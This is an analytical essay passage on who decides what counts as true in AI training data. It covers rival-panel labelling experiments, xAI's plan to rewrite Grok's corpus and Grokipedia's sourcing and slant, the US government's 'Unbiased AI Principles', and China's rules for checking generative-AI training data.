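Appeals could correct individual mistakes, as they do on Wikipedia's list of sources, but nobody seems to have measured whether they make truth labels less biased. People mostly appeal against decisions they dislike, so well-organised groups would probably win more corrections. Rechecking a random sample of labels would help find the errors that nobody complains about.

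Developers can also measure how much a model's answers depend on who labelled its training data. They can have two panels with opposing views label the same text independently, train one model on each set of labels, and compare the answers. Training is partly random, so they also need to compare models trained on identical labels. If two models trained on identical labels disagree on 20 of 1,000 test questions, and two trained on the opposing panels' labels disagree on 80, then roughly 60 answers depend on who did the labelling. The developers could recheck the labels behind those answers or have the system express more uncertainty about them.

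No one appears to have published this experiment for labels of fact and claim. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) provides the nearest evidence. It compared a model tuned to be right-wing with one tuned to be left-wing, and their policy recommendations mostly matched the intended politics. This is unsurprising because the tuning was meant to produce a lean. Honest panels that disagree about some facts would presumably affect a model's politics much less.

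Rival labels can't reveal a mistake that both panels make, such as the biologists' old count of 48 chromosomes.

### How small the bias can get

The best case for optimism starts from the fact that little of human knowledge divides people into camps. Hardly anyone has a political stake in the boiling point of acetone, for example. If developers certify only measurements, computations and proofs, labellers have few chances to apply their own opinions. Developers can also check for and correct skewed selection by sampling true statements from each side of a dispute, measuring what share of each sample the dataset contains, and adding what is missing. In the nuclear example, they would find the rates of 90 and 60 percent and could certify another 3,000 of the opponents' facts. Rival labels would then show which answers still depend on the labellers. Many of these answers would probably concern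 questions with weak evidence, on which a cautious system should be unsure anyway.

This correction still can't remove all the bias, because it needs a list of true statements to sample from, and there is no neutral way to write one. "Olkiluoto 3 opened more than 13 years late" is true, and so are "more than 12 years late" and "more than 11 years late". Anyone can turn one fact into any number of true statements, so the number of truths on each side means nothing until somebody decides which ones are worth counting. That decision depends on what they think is important about nuclear power.

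The prior has the same difficulty. Even if every hypothesis gets an equal chance, somebody has to decide what counts as one hypothesis. If the choices are "the reactor is safe" and "the reactor is unsafe", the probability that it is safe starts at one half. Splitting the second choice into "unsafe because of the cooling system" and "unsafe for some other reason" lowers that probability to one third. Inspections would soon make the difference unimportant for a real reactor, but if nobody can investigate a question, part of the difference will remain in the answer.

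## Who decides what counts as true in training data

Anyone who prepares a training corpus has to decide which truths are worth including and which sources to trust. Most developers do not announce these decisions. Since 2023, though, China's government, Elon Musk's company xAI and the US government have each publicly set a standard of truth for language models.

### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

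On 20 June 2025, Musk posted that the next version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and that xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. Ngo (2025), in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*, quotes his complaint that there is "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, Musk also asked users of X, his social network, to send in "divisive facts", which he described as politically incorrect but factually true. A collection of facts chosen for being divisive would be skewed even if every submission were true.

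Having a model rewrite a corpus improves it only if the model's error rate is lower than the share of false claims in the text. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 yes-or-no claims, of which 500 are false. The model correctly classifies 95 percent of the true claims and 95 percent of the false ones, and reverses every claim it classifies as false. It corrects 475 of the false claims but also makes 475 of the 9,500 true claims false, so the corpus still has 500 false claims. In general, the share of false claims after the rewrite equals the model's error rate. The new errors are also harder to find, because the model classifies them all as true and the original text is gone. Contextualization avoids this by keeping the original as a record of what somebody wrote.

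xAI does not seem to have said whether it ever retrained Grok on a rewritten corpus. The rocket company SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI in February 2026. The prospectus for its stock-market listing, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, calls Grok "truth-seeking" and presents its direct access to about 350 million daily posts on X as a strength in this respect. SpaceX defines truth-seeking as the pursuit of what is objectively true, grounded in evidence and logic. Few people would object to that, but the definition gives no way to settle a dispute about what the evidence shows. The posts on X are communication acts, so they help only if Grok can judge which of them to trust.

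### Grokipedia

The plan's most visible product is Grokipedia, a Grok-written encyclopedia that xAI launched on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Espinosa Wang (2026) reports in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA* that Grok started from a million of Wikipedia's most popular entries, then changed them and added material from elsewhere on the web. Fortune (2025) quotes Musk's description of how Grok assesses what on a page is true, partly true, false or missing.

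Grokipedia matters for training data even if xAI never trains on it, because other developers can collect its articles when they crawl the web. Chatbots and AI search tools already use it as a source. A March 2026 analysis found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems, compared with roughly 25 million of Wikipedia (cited in DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*).

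Grok also approves or rejects the corrections that readers suggest through a form. By early 2026 Grok was suggesting most of the changes as well, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Espinosa Wang found no public guidelines for these decisions.

In the first few months, Grok typically decided on a suggestion in about three minutes, but it stopped around 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson found 13,002 suggestions still waiting in the summer, including some to add that SpaceX had gone public. The record of past decisions was also unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, nine of ten accepted corrections to the article on the actress Prunella Scales appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include them. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok began processing suggestions again in late September. There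 is still no independent person or body to appeal to if Grok gets something wrong.

In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared Grokipedia's sources with Wikipedia's soon after Grokipedia launched. Grokipedia's articles were longer and had many more citations, but they drew on both good and bad websites, and a few cited conversations with Grok. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, quotes Mantzarlis's finding that nearly 22 percent of Grokipedia's articles relied on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2 percent of Wikipedia's. Triedman and Mantzarlis measured quality partly by the norms of Wikipedia's editors, whose judgement Musk rejects, and they warn that such lists are not objective verdicts. PolitiFact found that where Grokipedia's wording differed from Wikipedia's, the new material lacked supporting citations or introduced misleading or opinionated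 claims.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on political slant. It compares Wikipedia and Grokipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For each sentence, a program estimated the probability that its writer supported conservatives and subtracted the probability that its writer supported liberals. For example, Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a bill restricting abortion. Grokipedia's version begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate".

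For the 1,022 politicians who had voted in Congress, the difference between the two encyclopedias followed a simple line:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The voting score runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). A Republican at +0.5 gets a shift of about 0.18 to the right, and a Democrat at −0.5 gets about 0.05 to the left. The shift is zero at about −0.3, which explains why Democrats as a group barely moved. Koch and Posztos found no clear extra shift for 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political group had spent money. They suggest Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. Their program can't distinguish taking a side from describing a politician's positions, so part of the effect may be accurate description.

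These comparisons use Wikipedia as the baseline, but Wikipedia may be slanted too. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites earlier work which found that both encyclopedias mostly framed subjects in left-leaning ways, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia.

Musk's supporters regard that slant as the reason to build a rival. David Sacks, an investor who was then advising the White House on AI, wrote in September 2025 that left-wing activists controlled Wikipedia and that its use in training AI was "a huge problem", according to Observador's *Elon Musk lança Grokipedia, plataforma criada com IA concorrente da Wikipédia* (2025). Franziska Heine, head of Wikimedia's German branch, considers Grokipedia full of prejudice and cites its articles on the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and an alleged genocide of white South Africans. Despite his title, *Elon Musk's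 Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) is not entirely hostile and thinks Grok is good at finding obscure material that Wikipedia could use.

The critics' complaint about appeals seems stronger to me than their complaint about slant. Wikipedia's editors can also be biased, but readers can challenge their decisions in public.

### What the US government requires of vendors

In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the memo that put the order into practice that December, defines them as follows:

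- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer truthfully when users seek "factual information or analysis". They must give priority to getting history right, to scientific inquiry and to objectivity. Where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory", their answers must make the uncertainty clear.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be nonpartisan tools that do not favor "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

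The first principle applies only to requests for facts or analysis, so somebody has to separate these from requests for opinion, a distinction that respondents in Pew's survey found hard to make. The exception in the second principle is broad, since a developer could apparently keep a political slant by disclosing it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of a dogma, but the memo's definition leaves this example out.

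Neither principle requires a developer to label or rewrite training data. Vendors must provide documents, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* quotes the memo's description of these cards, which summarise the training process, known risks and benchmark scores. Agencies must get enough information to judge compliance, but they should avoid forcing vendors to reveal a model's weights (its internal numbers), according to ExecutiveGov's *OMB Memo Outlines Contractual Requirements to Ensure Compliance With Unbiased AI Principles*. An agency could learn from a summary of the training process that a developer filtered its data, but probably not which claims the developer treated as true.

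The agency that buys a model therefore judges whether it complies, and two agencies could reach different verdicts on the same model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies (Government Executive, 2025), and the memo also told them to modify existing contracts. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) required its buyers to include the principles in all new orders for language models. An agency can end the contract of a vendor that doesn't comply, but Trump's order first gives the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem. A vendor that loses a contract can use the ordinary procedures for disputes with the government, while a member of the public who thinks a model's answer is false has no comparable right.

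Supporters of the order can point to Google's image generator, which in 2024 drew America's founders and other historical figures with the wrong race or sex because Google had tried to make its pictures more diverse. Those images would rightly count as errors under a rule about historical accuracy. Critics worry about who applies the rule. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, urged technology companies to resist the order, which he considered an unconstitutional attempt to control political speech. Both points could be right, because a sensible definition of truthfulness gives little protection if the official who applies it has a stake in the answer.

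### China's rules for training data

China's rules apply to the data directly. A draft published by the government in April 2023 required providers of generative AI to "ensure" the veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, according to AGORA's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. No developer could guarantee this for text from the open web. The final rules, also available in English from CYRILLA, require providers only to take "effective measures" to improve these qualities. Seven government bodies issued the final rules, which took effect on 15 August 2023, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They cover services offered to the public in mainland China.

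The rules don't define truth or objectivity. A technical document from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, explains how to check data:

1. Before collecting text from a source, the provider assesses it, and must not use the source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal or unhealthy".
2. People then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole corpus, and at least 96 percent must pass.
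3. Programs check at least 10 percent of the corpus using keywords and classifiers, and at least 98 percent of that sample must pass.

These checks resemble the source sampling that would make fact-checking practical, but they mainly look for forbidden content. The list of risks includes undermining the state, damaging the country's image, and spreading "false and harmful information". The checks could easily miss a harmless falsehood, such as a wrong boiling point, and would very probably reject an accurate account of the army killing protesters in Beijing in 1989.

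The document's rules for labelled data come closer to requiring fact-checking. Providers must write instructions that help labellers produce truthful and accurate material, and check a sample from every batch. They must relabel any inaccurate content they find, and discard the whole batch if the sample contains illegal content. In 2025 the government turned much of the document into a national standard, which took effect that November.

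Providers make the first assessment themselves or hire someone to do it. Officials review that assessment before they allow a service that could influence public opinion. Users can complain to the provider or to the authorities. Chinese law lets companies challenge administrative decisions in general, but the rules on generative AI contain no procedure for arguing that a forbidden statement is true.

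The government presents the rules as a balance between safety and the development of the industry, and the change in wording from "ensure" to "effective measures" partly supports this. Freedom House, an American group that monitors civil liberties, sees them as a way to build censorship into chatbots. The list of forbidden content supports this view, although the same checks remove material that most countries would want excluded, such as incitement to terrorism.

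### One sentence under different standards

The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog compared what Wikipedia and Grokipedia say about how widely climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet. Wikipedia stated that the consensus was almost unanimous. Grokipedia wrote that critics consider such claims exaggerated, because reviews of the research classify papers selectively.

| Standard | Likely treatment of the sentence |
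|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Fact |
| Grokipedia | Disputed claim |
| US purchasing rules | Fact or uncertain claim, depending on the agency |
| Chinese data checks | Acceptable, and so is its denial |
| Contextualization | Something a named source said, which the model must then judge |

The American result depends on whether an official considers the evidence "contradictory". The Department of Energy, which now has to apply the principles, published a report in July 2025 by five scientists who dispute mainstream views of how serious warming is. An official who trusted that report might expect a model to express uncertainty about climate science, while an official at another agency might mark an answer that did so as inaccurate. Either answer would probably pass the Chinese checks because neither is forbidden.

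Grokipedia is right that critics make this argument. Among other work, they criticize a 2013 study by John Cook and colleagues, who examined the abstracts of 11,944 papers. About a third of the abstracts stated a position on the cause of warming, and 97 percent of those agreed that people contribute to it. Critics object to leaving the other two-thirds out of the 97 percent figure. The objection is weak because researchers seldom restate what their field already accepts, just as few astronomy papers mention that the Earth orbits the Sun.

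A dataset could therefore accurately record that Grokipedia published its sentence and still mislead a model if it left out the study and the reply to the critics. Under the strict definition of a verified fact, even Cook's 97 percent would count as a claim, because volunteers had to judge what each summary meant.
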